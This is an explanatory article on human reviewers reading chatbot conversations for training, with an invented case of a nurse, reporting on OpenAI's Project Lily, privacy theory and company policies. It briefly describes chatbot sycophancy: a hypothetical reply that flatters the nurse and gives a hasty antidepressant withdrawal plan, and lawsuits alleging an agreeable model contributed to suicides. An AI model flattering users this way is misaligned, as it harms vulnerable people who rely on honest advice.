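# Privacy limits on human review of user conversations in AI training and alignment

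## How user conversations reach human reviewers

Companies that build chatbots pay employees or contractors to read some user conversations. These reviewers rate the chatbot's replies, rank them against each other or rewrite poor ones. Developers use these judgements in alignment training, which follows pretraining on a huge body of text and adjusts the model to follow instructions and behave as the developer intends.

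Reviewers' ratings help make chatbots more useful and less likely to mislead or harm users. But the reviewers are strangers reading messages that users often believed only a machine would process. Companies can limit this intrusion by asking permission, stripping out names, adding statistical noise during training, showing reviewers invented conversations, or handing the reading to another AI system. Most of these measures also deprive reviewers of useful information, because the details that identify a person are often the ones needed to judge whether a reply was good.

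### Why developers want real conversations

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, even though it has other material to train on. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions information that human trainers provide and synthetic prompts that the company generates with its own models. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that it uses conversations because contact with real problems makes its models more accurate and improves their general capabilities and safety.

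The argument is plausible because a trainer who invents a question for pay knows what it is for and has no stake in the answer. Real users leave out the important fact until the fourth message, paste in a letter from a landlord, or ask for reassurance while pretending to ask for information. Some chatbot faults appear mainly in such conversations. For example, sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is hard to provoke with an imaginary user who has no preferred answer.

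### One conversation, from the chat window to the trained model

An invented case makes the route easier to follow. In late April a school nurse opens a chatbot and types this:

> I'm the school nurse in a town of 3,000. I've been on sertraline for two years and I want to be off it before my custody hearing on 14 May. My husband, Neil Pruitt, who works at Dunmore Feed, will use it against me. How fast can I stop?

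Abruptly stopping sertraline, a common antidepressant, can cause dizziness, anxiety and bad sleep, and the depression may come back. A good reply would therefore encourage her not to rush, and might also question her assumption that the treatment will count against her.

A user's message goes first to the company's servers. OpenAI states in its help page on consumer data that it stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. If the company's rules and the user's settings allow training on the user's chats, the conversation enters a pool that staff can draw on for review.

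No workforce could read every conversation in the pool, so the company takes a sample. It can choose conversations at random or select those with a particular feature, such as a thumbs-down from the user or a subject the model handles badly. Selecting by subject may well make it more likely that a conversation like the nurse's is reviewed, since bad answers about medicine and family law do real damage.

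Software then prepares the sample by detaching the account name and trying to mask identifying text, such as names and telephone numbers. This masking is called redaction. The filter determines how much of the nurse's message remains.

The company next passes the conversation to reviewers, many of whom work through outside firms. OpenAI says that it may send "select portions of content" to service providers for data annotation (rating and labelling), and that those providers must keep it confidential and secure. The reviewer sees the conversation, one or more replies, and guidelines for judging the replies.

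Suppose a reviewer sees the nurse's message with two replies. Reply A praises her for taking charge of her health and gives her a ten-day plan for stopping the drug. Reply B explains that stopping quickly could make her ill just when she has to appear in court, urges her to talk to whoever prescribes the drug, and suggests asking her lawyer whether the treatment matters at all. The reviewer picks B, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. On other tasks, the reviewer scores a single reply or writes a better one.

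Engineers can use a rewritten reply directly in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good replies. They pair the nurse's message with the improved answer and adjust the model to make it more likely to give that answer to that message, and similar answers to similar messages.

Preference labels take a longer way round. Engineers gather many thousands of them and train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a numerical score. In the usual method, the difference between two scores determines how probable it is that a reviewer would prefer one reply to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

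P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If B scores two points more than A, the probability is about 0.88. Training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the choices reviewers made, so in this case it raises B's score and lowers A's.

The final stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot produces new replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards replies that score highly. One reviewer's choice between two answers about sertraline can therefore very slightly affect how the chatbot answers another user who wants to stop taking a medicine quickly.

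The reward model can learn from the label "B is better than A" only if it also receives both replies and the message they answer. Engineers may use the same message again as a prompt during RLHF. Copies of the nurse's words therefore remain in one or more training sets after the reviewer has chosen a reply.

### Exposure to reviewers and memorisation

The nurse can lose privacy at two points along this route, and the losses have different causes.

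A user's conversation is exposed as soon as a reviewer reads it, whatever the model later learns from it. A reviewer might learn, for example, that a school nurse in a small town takes an antidepressant and is fighting for custody, and deleting the file afterwards does not erase that knowledge. The reviewer may live on another continent or in the next county.

Memorisation happens later, inside the model. A trained model can retain pieces of its training text and reproduce them for other people. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) note in *Trust No Bot* that language models tend to memorise large amounts of data, which makes them prone to leaking it. Another user who asks about Neil Pruitt or Dunmore Feed could then receive a sentence from his wife's conversation. Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct path to such a leak because it trains the chatbot itself on the text. A reward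 model usually stays inside the company, where fewer people can query it. Text that occurs only once in training is also generally less likely to be reproduced than text that recurs. It is therefore uncertain whether a model will memorise any one user's conversation, but a reviewer who opens the task is certain to see it.

Preventing memorisation does not prevent exposure to reviewers. Even if nobody could recover any trace of the nurse's message from the finished model, the reviewer would still have read it to produce the label that training needs. A company that used the ratings only to measure its chatbot, and never to train it, would also expose the message to a reviewer, but without causing memorisation. Conversely, a developer who trains on raw conversations that nobody reads creates a risk of memorisation but exposes no one to a reviewer.

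Companies' privacy assurances often cover either who reads users' conversations or what the model retains from them, but not both. A company may promise that its model will not repeat what users tell it without saying who reads the conversations. Confidentiality clauses in contractors' agreements do not affect what the model retains.

### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), by Joseph Cox of 404 Media, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read a continuous stream of real ChatGPT prompts for a project known internally as Project Lily. They can see whole conversations, and some of what they see is sensitive and personal. The article, published on 14 September, draws on leaked internal documents, real prompts and a conversation with someone who works on the prompts.

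The contractors do not see usernames, but a more informative summary of ChatGPT's "memories" of the user can appear above the prompt. These memories are facts about the user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the summary can reveal a user's earlier uses of the chatbot and hint at their whereabouts. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which also relies on 404 Media's reporting, adds that the summary can include hobbies and background details.

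The nurse's message gives the size of her town but not its name. If she had asked the week before about parking near the county courthouse, or about a vaccination form for her school, a summary of her past use could identify the town. A reviewer who opens one conversation may therefore see information from several.

According to Cox, the work has two main aims. The first is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which has become a serious problem for OpenAI because plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that its overly agreeable GPT-4o model contributed to users' suicides. The second is to stop the chatbot from presenting itself as human. Tech Times UK reports that the guidelines allow ChatGPT to write "I found some information" but not to claim that it has a profession or knows what an experience is like. Reviewers also check whether the reply answers the question, and they mark it down for condescension,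 emojis and stock "AI-speak".

These are mostly judgements of manner. Tech Times UK reports that Project Lily does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and that it runs separately from the safety teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. If so, a Lily reviewer who received the nurse's conversation would learn about her antidepressant and her custody case in order to decide whether the reply flattered her. The flattery in Reply A is a real fault that the reviewer ought to catch. Another team might have to judge whether a ten-day plan for stopping the antidepressant is medically sound, so another person might also read the conversation.

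OpenAI says it uses a model called Privacy Filter to try to remove personal information before prompts reach the reviewers. The company acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through, so the evidence for this does not depend on an anonymous worker's account. Tech Times UK reports that such details get through especially in shorter sessions. The acknowledgment does not establish how often the filter fails.

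Accounts of the project differ on how the company uses the ratings. Cox writes that contractors are training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK calls the project an evaluation process. Reviewers see the conversations in both cases, but the risk that the model memorises them is different, because a company that only evaluates its model does not train it on the text.

The person who works on the prompts told Cox that users probably do not know that people read their chats and would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing them. One worker's impression is weak evidence of what more than 900 million users believe. Tech Times UK also reports that people routinely ask the chatbot to keep a secret, which fits with that impression.

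Hundreds of reviewers can read only a small fraction of what users write. If 500 reviewers each read 100 conversations a day, that comes to 50,000 a day, or about 18 million a year, which is one conversation for every 50 users. If the sampling is random, reviewers will probably never read the nurse's conversations, but they will read those of millions of other people.

The workforce extends well beyond Project Lily. According to an internal document cited in Cox's second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), OpenAI's various projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked through Mercor, which recruits people for AI training. Some contractors only check other contractors' work, so more than one person may read the same conversation.

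Exposing conversations to reviewers may sometimes do very little for training. Contractors may not use AI, even the grammar checker Grammarly, for their ratings and critiques, but Cox's sources described dismissals for doing so. A contractor who pastes a user's conversation into an outside chatbot to draft a critique gives the text to another company and submits a machine's judgement when OpenAI paid for a person's. Another worker, who has rated replies for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst reply. A handful of anonymous interviews can't show how common this is. When it happens, the user loses as much privacy as in any other review, and the resulting label is worthless for training.

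### Other companies

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, confirmed to 404 Media that it too uses human review to improve its models. Constantin adds that the review covers only users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. But the nurse's message would point to her even with no account attached. Constantin also notes that Google's Gemini includes a notice that humans review some saved chats.

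Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, reported that at least hundreds of contractors see prompts and images uploaded by users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. A person who works on the prompts said that faces are "always uncensored". Many of the requests are sexual, and some involve photographs of women who, as far as the reviewer can tell, may never have consented. The contractors judge the quality of the edits and do not screen for abuse. They are told to compare two edited images side by side and go with their first impression, which is a simple form of preference labeling. The case also shows that review can expose people who never used the chatbot, such as the women in these photographs, or Neil Pruitt, who never typed anything to his wife's chatbot.

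A year earlier, in August 2025, four contractors who worked on Meta's chatbot had told Business Insider something similar. Meta had hired them through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier. Smith reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (2025) that users had given the chatbot their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some talked to it as they would to a friend or a lover and sent explicit photographs. Two of the workers said they had seen selfies, according to Shibu's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (2025).

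The four contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common in their Meta projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley clients. Because they had seen several companies' material, their comparison suggests that how much personal data a reviewer sees depends partly on the company's choices. However, four people are too few to establish a rate, and their projects may have been unusual. A Meta spokesperson told Smith that the company intentionally limits the personal information contractors see, but permits them to access some of it on projects about personalisation, where the chatbot is supposed to adapt to the individual user. This may partly explain the difference, since a reviewer can hardly judge whether a reply suits a particular person without knowing something about that person.

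Human review of user recordings is older than chatbots. Smith recalls reports that Apple's contractors heard sensitive recordings from the voice assistant Siri, and that thousands of Amazon workers transcribed clips from Alexa. Those recordings were often short commands or accidental activations, whereas a chatbot conversation is written on purpose and can run to many pages.

### How much people disclose

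Mireshghallah and colleagues sought to estimate how often a reviewer would encounter private information, which contractors' recollections cannot establish. They used WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from people who agreed to share what they wrote in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address, and used a commercial detector to find personally identifiable information such as names, organisations and email addresses. They also had GPT-4 sort the conversations by task, and used language models to label sensitive subjects that the detector was not designed to find.

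More than 70 per cent of the queries contained something the detector flagged. Almost 15 per cent mentioned another kind of sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences. These figures describe what was left after WildChat's curators ran one round of automatic removal.

The first figure overstates the danger. Most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, and a name in a conversation may not belong to anyone real. The detector found a person's name in 89 per cent of requests for stories, where many of the names must be those of characters. It also mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses. Requests for personal advice are closer to the nurse's case, and 63 per cent of them contained a person's name, more likely that of a husband, boss or friend. Less expectedly, 48 per cent of translation requests also contained a person's name, perhaps because people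 paste in whole letters and documents.

The 15 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how often a reviewer would read something embarrassing. Mireshghallah and colleagues warn, however, that WildChat's data collection may have attracted people with more sensitive or forbidden requests than ordinary customers have. Its users had also agreed to share their conversations, which could have made others more careful. These effects would bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. If the rate held for a company's review pool, a reviewer who read 100 queries a day would see about 15 such disclosures.

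The nurse's message would count under both headings. A detector of this kind would probably flag her husband's name and employer. Her antidepressant and custody case fall under the other heading, and they are what she would least want a stranger to know.

WildChat's conversations come from an earlier generation of chatbots, and people's habits have changed since. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask chatbots personal questions that have no objective answer, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. They analysed 68,000 prompts from public collections, including WildChat, and 140,000 that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories. Such questions became more common over time in both datasets. In the public collections, which ran from 2023 to 2026, they were also more common among younger users. The study did not measure how much people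 reveal, but someone who asks whether to leave a husband will probably reveal something about the marriage.

The volunteers often did not realize how much they used chatbots in this way, and expressed dissatisfaction when the researchers' tool showed them. People who have not noticed how often they ask such questions are unlikely to have thought much about who else might read them.

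## Contextual integrity as a test of who may read a conversation

The nurse would probably be surprised to learn that a contractor had read her message, but surprise alone does not show that anyone wronged her. People often do nothing wrong when they pass on what they learn from others, as when a family doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a specialist or a teacher tells a parent about a child's marks. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information and privacy, developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why some transfers of information violate privacy and others do not.

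Nissenbaum began with surveillance in public places. Older theories of privacy had trouble explaining why anyone should object to it, since people in a street are already on view. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which information passes, so people who gather or spread it must follow those norms. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she describes a right to live in a world where our expectations about the flow of personal information "are, for the most part, met".

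In this theory, a setting is a part of social life, such as health care, education or friendship. It has typical roles and activities, norms, and purposes that the norms serve. For example, patients tell doctors embarrassing things, and doctors keep them confidential, because health care exists to relieve illness and would do it badly otherwise.

### The five parameters

Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five parameters. Three are people in particular roles: the sender, the recipient, and the subject, whom the information is about. The fourth is the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information may pass. Under confidentiality, for example, the recipient may not pass the information on. Other principles include consent, payment, need, and legal compulsion, as when a witness testifies under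 oath.

Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that an analyst has to specify all five parameters of an information flow, because a description that omits one is ambiguous. For example, defenders of street cameras may say that passers-by could already see one another. Nissenbaum answers that cameras remove reciprocity, which is a transmission principle, because people on camera cannot see who is watching them.

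The nurse's message goes through two flows before a reviewer rates the reply.

| Parameter | The nurse writes to the chatbot | The company passes the conversation to a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A woman who wants advice | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Recipient | The chatbot and the company behind it | A reviewer who has no part in helping her |
| Subject | The nurse and her husband | The same two people |
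| Type of information | Her medicine, her legal worries, a failing marriage | The same, perhaps with a summary of her earlier chats |
| Transmission principle | She gives it in return for an answer and probably expects it to go no further | The company's terms permit the transfer, and a contract binds the reviewer's firm to confidentiality |

The sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all differ between the two flows. The type of information may differ too, if a summary of the nurse's past use appears above her message, as it can in Project Lily. In a similar example from Nissenbaum, people feel angry or disappointed when a good friend tells others the details of their troubled marriage. The friend has broken a confidence even if the listener lives far away and never meets the couple.

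The company could reply that its terms allowed review from the start, so nothing changed after the nurse sent her message. That defence works only if users know about the terms and can refuse them.

### People named in other people's conversations

The message is also about Neil Pruitt. His wife gives his name and employer, reveals that he is in a custody dispute, and predicts that he will use her medical treatment against her. He has not agreed to any of this and cannot correct it. The custody hearing implies that the message also concerns a child, who has even less say in what is shared.

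The nurse did nothing improper by mentioning Neil. People could hardly get advice about a marriage if they needed their spouse's permission first, and the norms of medicine, law and friendship let them speak freely about others. Those norms protect the absent person by limiting what the listener may repeat. A lawyer who hears about Neil from his wife, for example, may not tell strangers. When a company passes the conversation to a contractor, both Neil and his wife lose that protection.

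Consent, as Nissenbaum usually describes it, comes from the subject of the information. The nurse can consent for herself, but she can't give her husband's consent through her account settings. The company couldn't sensibly ask him either, because he would learn from the request that his wife had discussed him with a chatbot shortly before they meet in court. Consent therefore does little to protect people in Neil's position, and the names in WildChat's requests for personal advice suggest there are many of them.

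### From a breach to a verdict

Nissenbaum calls a departure from a setting's established norms a prima facie violation, meaning a breach at first sight that a fuller assessment may excuse. In the book she gives a nine-step procedure. In the first six steps, an analyst describes the new practice, identifies the setting, the people and the transmission principles, and finds the norms that the practice breaks. In the last three, the analyst judges whether the breach is justified by considering who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and freedom, and then whether the practice serves the setting's own purposes.

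The last consideration can count against the individual. Physicians must report certain diseases to public health officials despite patient confidentiality. Nissenbaum accepts this exception because it supports the values of health care, not because of a general trade-off between patients' interests and everyone else's.

If health care supplies the norms for the nurse's message, review has something in its favour, since a reviewer who rejects Reply A and its ten-day plan may spare later users a bad withdrawal. The best precedent is perhaps the teaching hospital, which Nissenbaum mentions as a setting nested within health care. Trainees there learn from real patients, but the patients generally know that trainees are present, and the trainees owe them the same confidentiality that doctors do.

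Nissenbaum's defence of medical secrecy is, however, a reason against human review. Patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. If the nurse knew about the reviewers, she might leave out that she has taken sertraline for two years, and the chatbot would give worse advice.

The strength of the case for review therefore depends on what the reviewer is checking. A clinician who checks whether the withdrawal advice is safe serves the nurse's purpose in writing. A reviewer who reads about her custody case to penalize emojis has a much weaker claim, because a conversation about holiday plans would work equally well for that task. The five parameters capture this difference poorly because none of them covers what the recipient does with the information. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter for use,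 and in the 2019 article she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

### A survey of 300 ChatGPT users

Applying the theory requires some idea of what users expect. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Washington, surveyed 300 adult ChatGPT users in the United States. The sample had higher proportions of men, Democrats and college graduates than the country as a whole.

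Eighty-two per cent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and they considered them more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Many still discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT, with 47 per cent using it for health or wellness advice, 27 per cent for mental health support and 13 per cent for legal guidance. They did so even though, on average, they doubted that their chats would stay private, rating that statement 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

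In the main experiment, each participant read 30 short scenarios about the sharing of their own ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details:

- who received the conversations
- where the recipient was based
- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether anyone had asked or told the user
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained personally identifying information

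Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them. Linear mixed models, fitted to the 9,000 responses to each question, were used to estimate the effect of each detail while accounting for some people giving consistently higher ratings than others.

The baseline scenario for the comparison has every safeguard. A hospital in the United States receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience of AI. The user has consented in advance, and the conversations are anonymous and contain no identifying information. The table shows how changing one detail affected the ratings.

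| Scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard in place | 41.4 | 62.4 |
| User told about the collection but not asked | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| User not told | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying information left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Big tech company instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
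| Purpose is training future AI models | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Only conversations about health | −0.4 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) |

Even with every safeguard, the sharing scored 41 for appropriateness, which is below neutral. If the company tells users nothing and drops the other two safeguards, the model predicts a score of about 34, so the safeguards make only a small difference. The evidence that anonymity affects appropriateness is also weaker than reported. Tran and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001, but their estimate and standard error imply about 0.02.

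Tran and colleagues conclude that users care most about being asked in advance and having personal information removed. Their results on consent suggest a narrower claim, that respondents minded secrecy more than the lack of a choice. Ratings fell when nobody had told the user about the collection, but asking permission earned hardly more approval than informing people.

The recipient made no detectable difference to the ratings, which fits poorly with contextual integrity. Part of the reason may be that participants read too quickly. In a pilot, the researchers made participants spend at least five seconds on each scenario. The survey took notably longer, which suggests that many people normally read faster than that, but the researchers dropped the rule because participants liked the survey less. Someone skimming 30 nearly identical paragraphs could easily miss a change from a hospital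 to an insurance company. The three details that did affect ratings were also the last three in every scenario.

Other questions in the same survey fit the theory better. Respondents' average willingness to give a chatbot their chat history in return for more personal replies was 63, but it was only 27 when the history would be used to make their social media posts more popular. The information was the same, but its destination and purpose differed. The comparison is only suggestive because the researchers added these questions after registering their original plan and worded the two differently.

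None of the scenarios mentioned a person reading the conversations or involved a chat in which someone else had named the respondent. This makes it hard to infer what users think of contractors reading their chats, and even harder to infer what people like Neil would think.

### Which setting a chatbot belongs to

An analyst needs to know the setting before looking for its norms. This is hard with a chatbot, which may serve the same user as therapist, tutor and colleague in one afternoon. The nurse's message alone raises questions for a doctor and a lawyer. Nissenbaum (2007) acknowledged a similar difficulty with web search in *Privacy in Context*, an essay with the same title as the later book. She wrote that in newer settings, even determining the nature of the setting is a challenge.

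Her usual solution is to apply the norms of the activity, whatever technology people use for it. Bank customers can expect the same rules about their information online as in a branch, and people who search the web resemble readers in a library. By this reasoning, the nurse is seeking medical and legal advice. Doctors and lawyers both owe confidentiality, so it matters little whether medical or legal norms apply. A programmer who pastes an employer's code into the same chatbot is subject to workplace norms instead.

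Contextual integrity is hard to apply here because norms attach to roles, and a chatbot does not hold the role of doctor or lawyer and has no licence to lose. A company might say that its users are customers, who are used to hearing that a business may record their calls for training. Tran and colleagues' results give some support to treating all chatbot use as one setting, since ratings hardly differed between conversations about health and conversations about work. But participants who skimmed the scenarios would have produced the same result.

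### Privacy as control

Many people would say, more simply, that anyone the user allows may read a conversation. This view treats privacy as a form of control. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Shmatikov quotes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, described privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves".

The consent view allows for differences between people. One nurse might be glad for a reviewer to see her conversation if the next person gets better advice, while another would be horrified, and no general norm can suit both. The view also makes some violations easy to recognise, since a company that never discloses a practice has plainly not obtained consent to it.

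In the 2007 essay, Nissenbaum treats control as one transmission principle among many. A court, for example, can compel a witness to reveal things without violating anyone's privacy. She also doubts that consent works well online. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that the consent model assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree, and that clearer privacy policies will not fix this. A user who accepts the terms in January does not know what she will need to ask in April. Nissenbaum prefers norms for each setting that limit what companies may collect and share.

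Neil's situation poses a further problem for the control view. Facts about a marriage concern both spouses, who may disagree about what to do with those facts. If each spouse controls information about themselves, the nurse cannot describe her own predicament without taking some of that control from her husband.

### Custom and new technology

Contextual integrity favours existing custom because any departure from established norms counts against a new practice. Nissenbaum concedes in the book that the theory in its basic form is "inherently conservative". She replies that a breach is a reason to investigate, and that a new practice may prevail if its defenders can show that it is morally better. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise among different interests.

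In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, O'Neill (2022) extended contextual integrity beyond privacy and counted its presumption in favour of custom among its attractions. Van de Poel (2022) responded in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* that such caution may be a problem when people face new kinds of moral problems. O'Neill answered that the approach has ways to balance caution against the need for change, including a mechanism for re-evaluating existing practices, norms and values.

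Custom can also change in a company's favour. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), argues that firms can change their practices gradually, so that each new practice becomes the standard for judging the next. Contractors listened to Siri recordings before others read chatbot conversations, and if users come to take such review for granted, it will no longer violate their expectations. Nissenbaum hopes that well-established settings will resist such gradual change, and the second stage of her theory lets an analyst condemn even a norm that everyone accepts. But someone has to question the norm first, and people seldom complain about practices they expect.

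Diamantis also objects that the theory is indeterminate. A neutral judge would have to choose among rival descriptions of the setting and then weigh freedom, efficiency, security and much else, with no ranking among them. Comparisons with older settings can also weaken privacy. If Google resembles a public library, it could claim the right to check people's identity before they search, because libraries do so before issuing a card. Diamantis expects this uncertainty to favour whichever side can afford better lawyers. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, likewise worries that an ill-intentioned person could manipulate the evaluation.

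Nissenbaum has since dropped the requirement to find an older practice for comparison. In the 2019 article she writes that an analyst can map a new flow with the five parameters and then assess directly how it affects people's interests, society's values and the purposes of the setting. Direct assessment relies more on the open-ended weighing that troubles Diamantis. The theory is therefore more reliable for describing what human review changes than for deciding whether the change is acceptable, particularly when the company that runs the review also does the weighing. Diamantis offers no replacement and concedes that every rival theory may be worse.

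### Loose use of the theory in AI research

Researchers who study language models have eagerly adopted contextual integrity, but often without its harder parts. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, checked nine works against four of the theory's principles. Seven specified all five parameters of an information flow. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow; the others mostly tried to stop particular kinds of data from leaking, to share as little as possible or to comply with a law. None worked from actual privacy norms or assessed whether the norms were legitimate.

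Laws and survey answers are not the same as norms, though the usual shortcut was to treat them as if they were. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy, and people may dislike disease reporting that serves public health. By this standard, Tran and colleagues measured preferences, which are at most a starting point for finding norms. Their scenarios also never state who shared the conversations, which is one of the five parameters. The WildChat counts of names and sensitive subjects are even more limited because they cover only the type of information, not where it went.

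Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss such work, but they ask researchers to say plainly when they are measuring preferences or protecting certain categories of data, so that nobody mistakes the result for a finding that a practice respects privacy. The same caution applies to a company that calls conversations private after removing names from them.

### What each protection can change

Nissenbaum points out that regulators and designers can adjust five parameters of an information flow. Debates about regulation often assume that the only choice is to allow the flow or stop it.

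Notices, consent settings and confidentiality agreements change the transmission principle, so the contractor reads the same message from the nurse under different conditions. Redaction changes the type of information, because the contractor learns less from a message without a name, a job or a town. It may also hide who the subject is. A synthetic conversation has no real subject unless the model that wrote it copied a real conversation.

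A company can change the recipient by giving medical conversations to its own clinicians or by having an AI system read them, though it is debatable whether a machine's reading counts as an information flow. It can also change the sender by having users agree, before they write anything, to share their conversations with researchers, as WildChat's users did, instead of passing on messages that people wrote for another purpose.

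Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result, usually applies to a later flow of information, from the trained model to other users. It limits what those users can learn about the nurse but doesn't change how much of her message the contractor can read.

Her consent does not protect Neil. A confidentiality agreement protects him as much as it protects her, as do measures that remove his name or keep people from reading the conversation, and none of these requires asking him.

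## What users are told, what they can refuse and what the law requires

OpenAI discloses in only some of its documents that people may read users' conversations. Its help page about how conversations improve its models explains the training and how to opt out, but does not mention human readers. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the vendors that receive personal data, from hosting firms to payment processors, but does not include firms that rate conversations. On a separate help page about consumer data, OpenAI writes that a limited number of staff and service providers may access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want "reviewed or used".

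404 Media asked OpenAI to show where it tells users that humans may read their chats. According to Constantin, the company pointed to a help page only after the article on Project Lily came out. Users may be more likely to see the company's public privacy page, where OpenAI assures them that "you're in control of your data".

### What the companies' policies allow

Anthropic explains its policies across several help pages, including *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* and *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Google (2026) gives the bluntest warning in its Gemini Apps Privacy Hub. It tells users that people, some from outside firms, review some of the data, and asks them not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

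The table compares the consumer versions of the three chatbots. Business customers often get stricter privacy terms. For example, OpenAI does not train on their content by default.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people read chats? | Yes, both staff and outside firms | Yes, a small number of people involved in training, after the company detaches the user ID | Yes, including reviewers from outside firms |
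| Default | Training is on | Users must choose before they can continue | Training is on |
| How to refuse | Change the data controls or use the privacy portal; this covers new conversations only | Change the privacy settings; this does not affect training that has already started | Turn off saved activity; Google still keeps chats for up to 72 hours |
| What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down releases | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Whatever the user reports through feedback, even after an opt-out | Google processes feedback even when saving is off |
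| What remains after deletion | Copies that OpenAI has already detached from the account, with no stated limit | Deletion overrides the usual period, which is five years with training allowed and 30 days without | Chats that a person has reviewed, for up to three years |

Accounts of Anthropic's default differ. Constantin describes human review as limited to users who switch the setting on. But ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy that permits training "unless you opt out". Both descriptions could fit the pop-up that Anthropic (2025) showed existing users, who had until 8 October to choose a setting if they wanted to keep using Claude. According to press reports at the time, the switch in the pop-up was already on, so someone who clicked "accept" without changing it would have allowed training.

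Feedback buttons can undo a refusal. Suppose the school nurse opted out in January, and in April ChatGPT gives her the ten-day plan for stopping sertraline. She realises the plan is dangerous and presses thumbs-down. OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation, including her custody case and her husband's name. Few people would guess that one click hands over everything they wrote. If the button explained this clearly, the company could convincingly argue that she chose to send a complaint, which its engineers cannot understand without the conversation. People also tend to press the button when a reply is notably bad or good, so the rule applies most often to the conversations that are most useful to the company.

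Anthropic has a further exception for conversations that its systems flag for safety review. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use these to improve its detection of harmful content, including by training models for its safety team. Users cannot refuse this use through the training switch.

According to Google (2025), deleting an account's activity does not delete the reviewed chats covered by its three-year rule, because it stores them separately and does not connect them to the user's account. Terms.Law, a legal information site, describes the rule as still in force in 2026. OpenAI's exception for "de-identified" copies works similarly. Both companies treat a conversation as no longer the user's once they have removed the link to her account. The nurse could therefore lose the power to delete a message that still identifies her.

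King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Meta and Microsoft also train on consumer chats by default. Meta's terms for its AI products that year allowed both automated and manual review of conversations. Microsoft let Copilot users switch off training, but Meta offered Americans no equivalent switch. Switching off training may not stop human review, because a company may consider reading chats only to evaluate its model or investigate abuse to be outside the user's refusal. OpenAI's opt-out covers access "to improve model performance", which is broad enough to include evaluation, but staff and vendors may still read those users' chats to investigate abuse or handle legal matters.

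### Two studies of the policies

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By one estimate, these companies together have nearly 90 per cent of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents about the chatbot. They also opened new accounts to collect what new users would see. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law and partly from European law, and added their own categories for model training.

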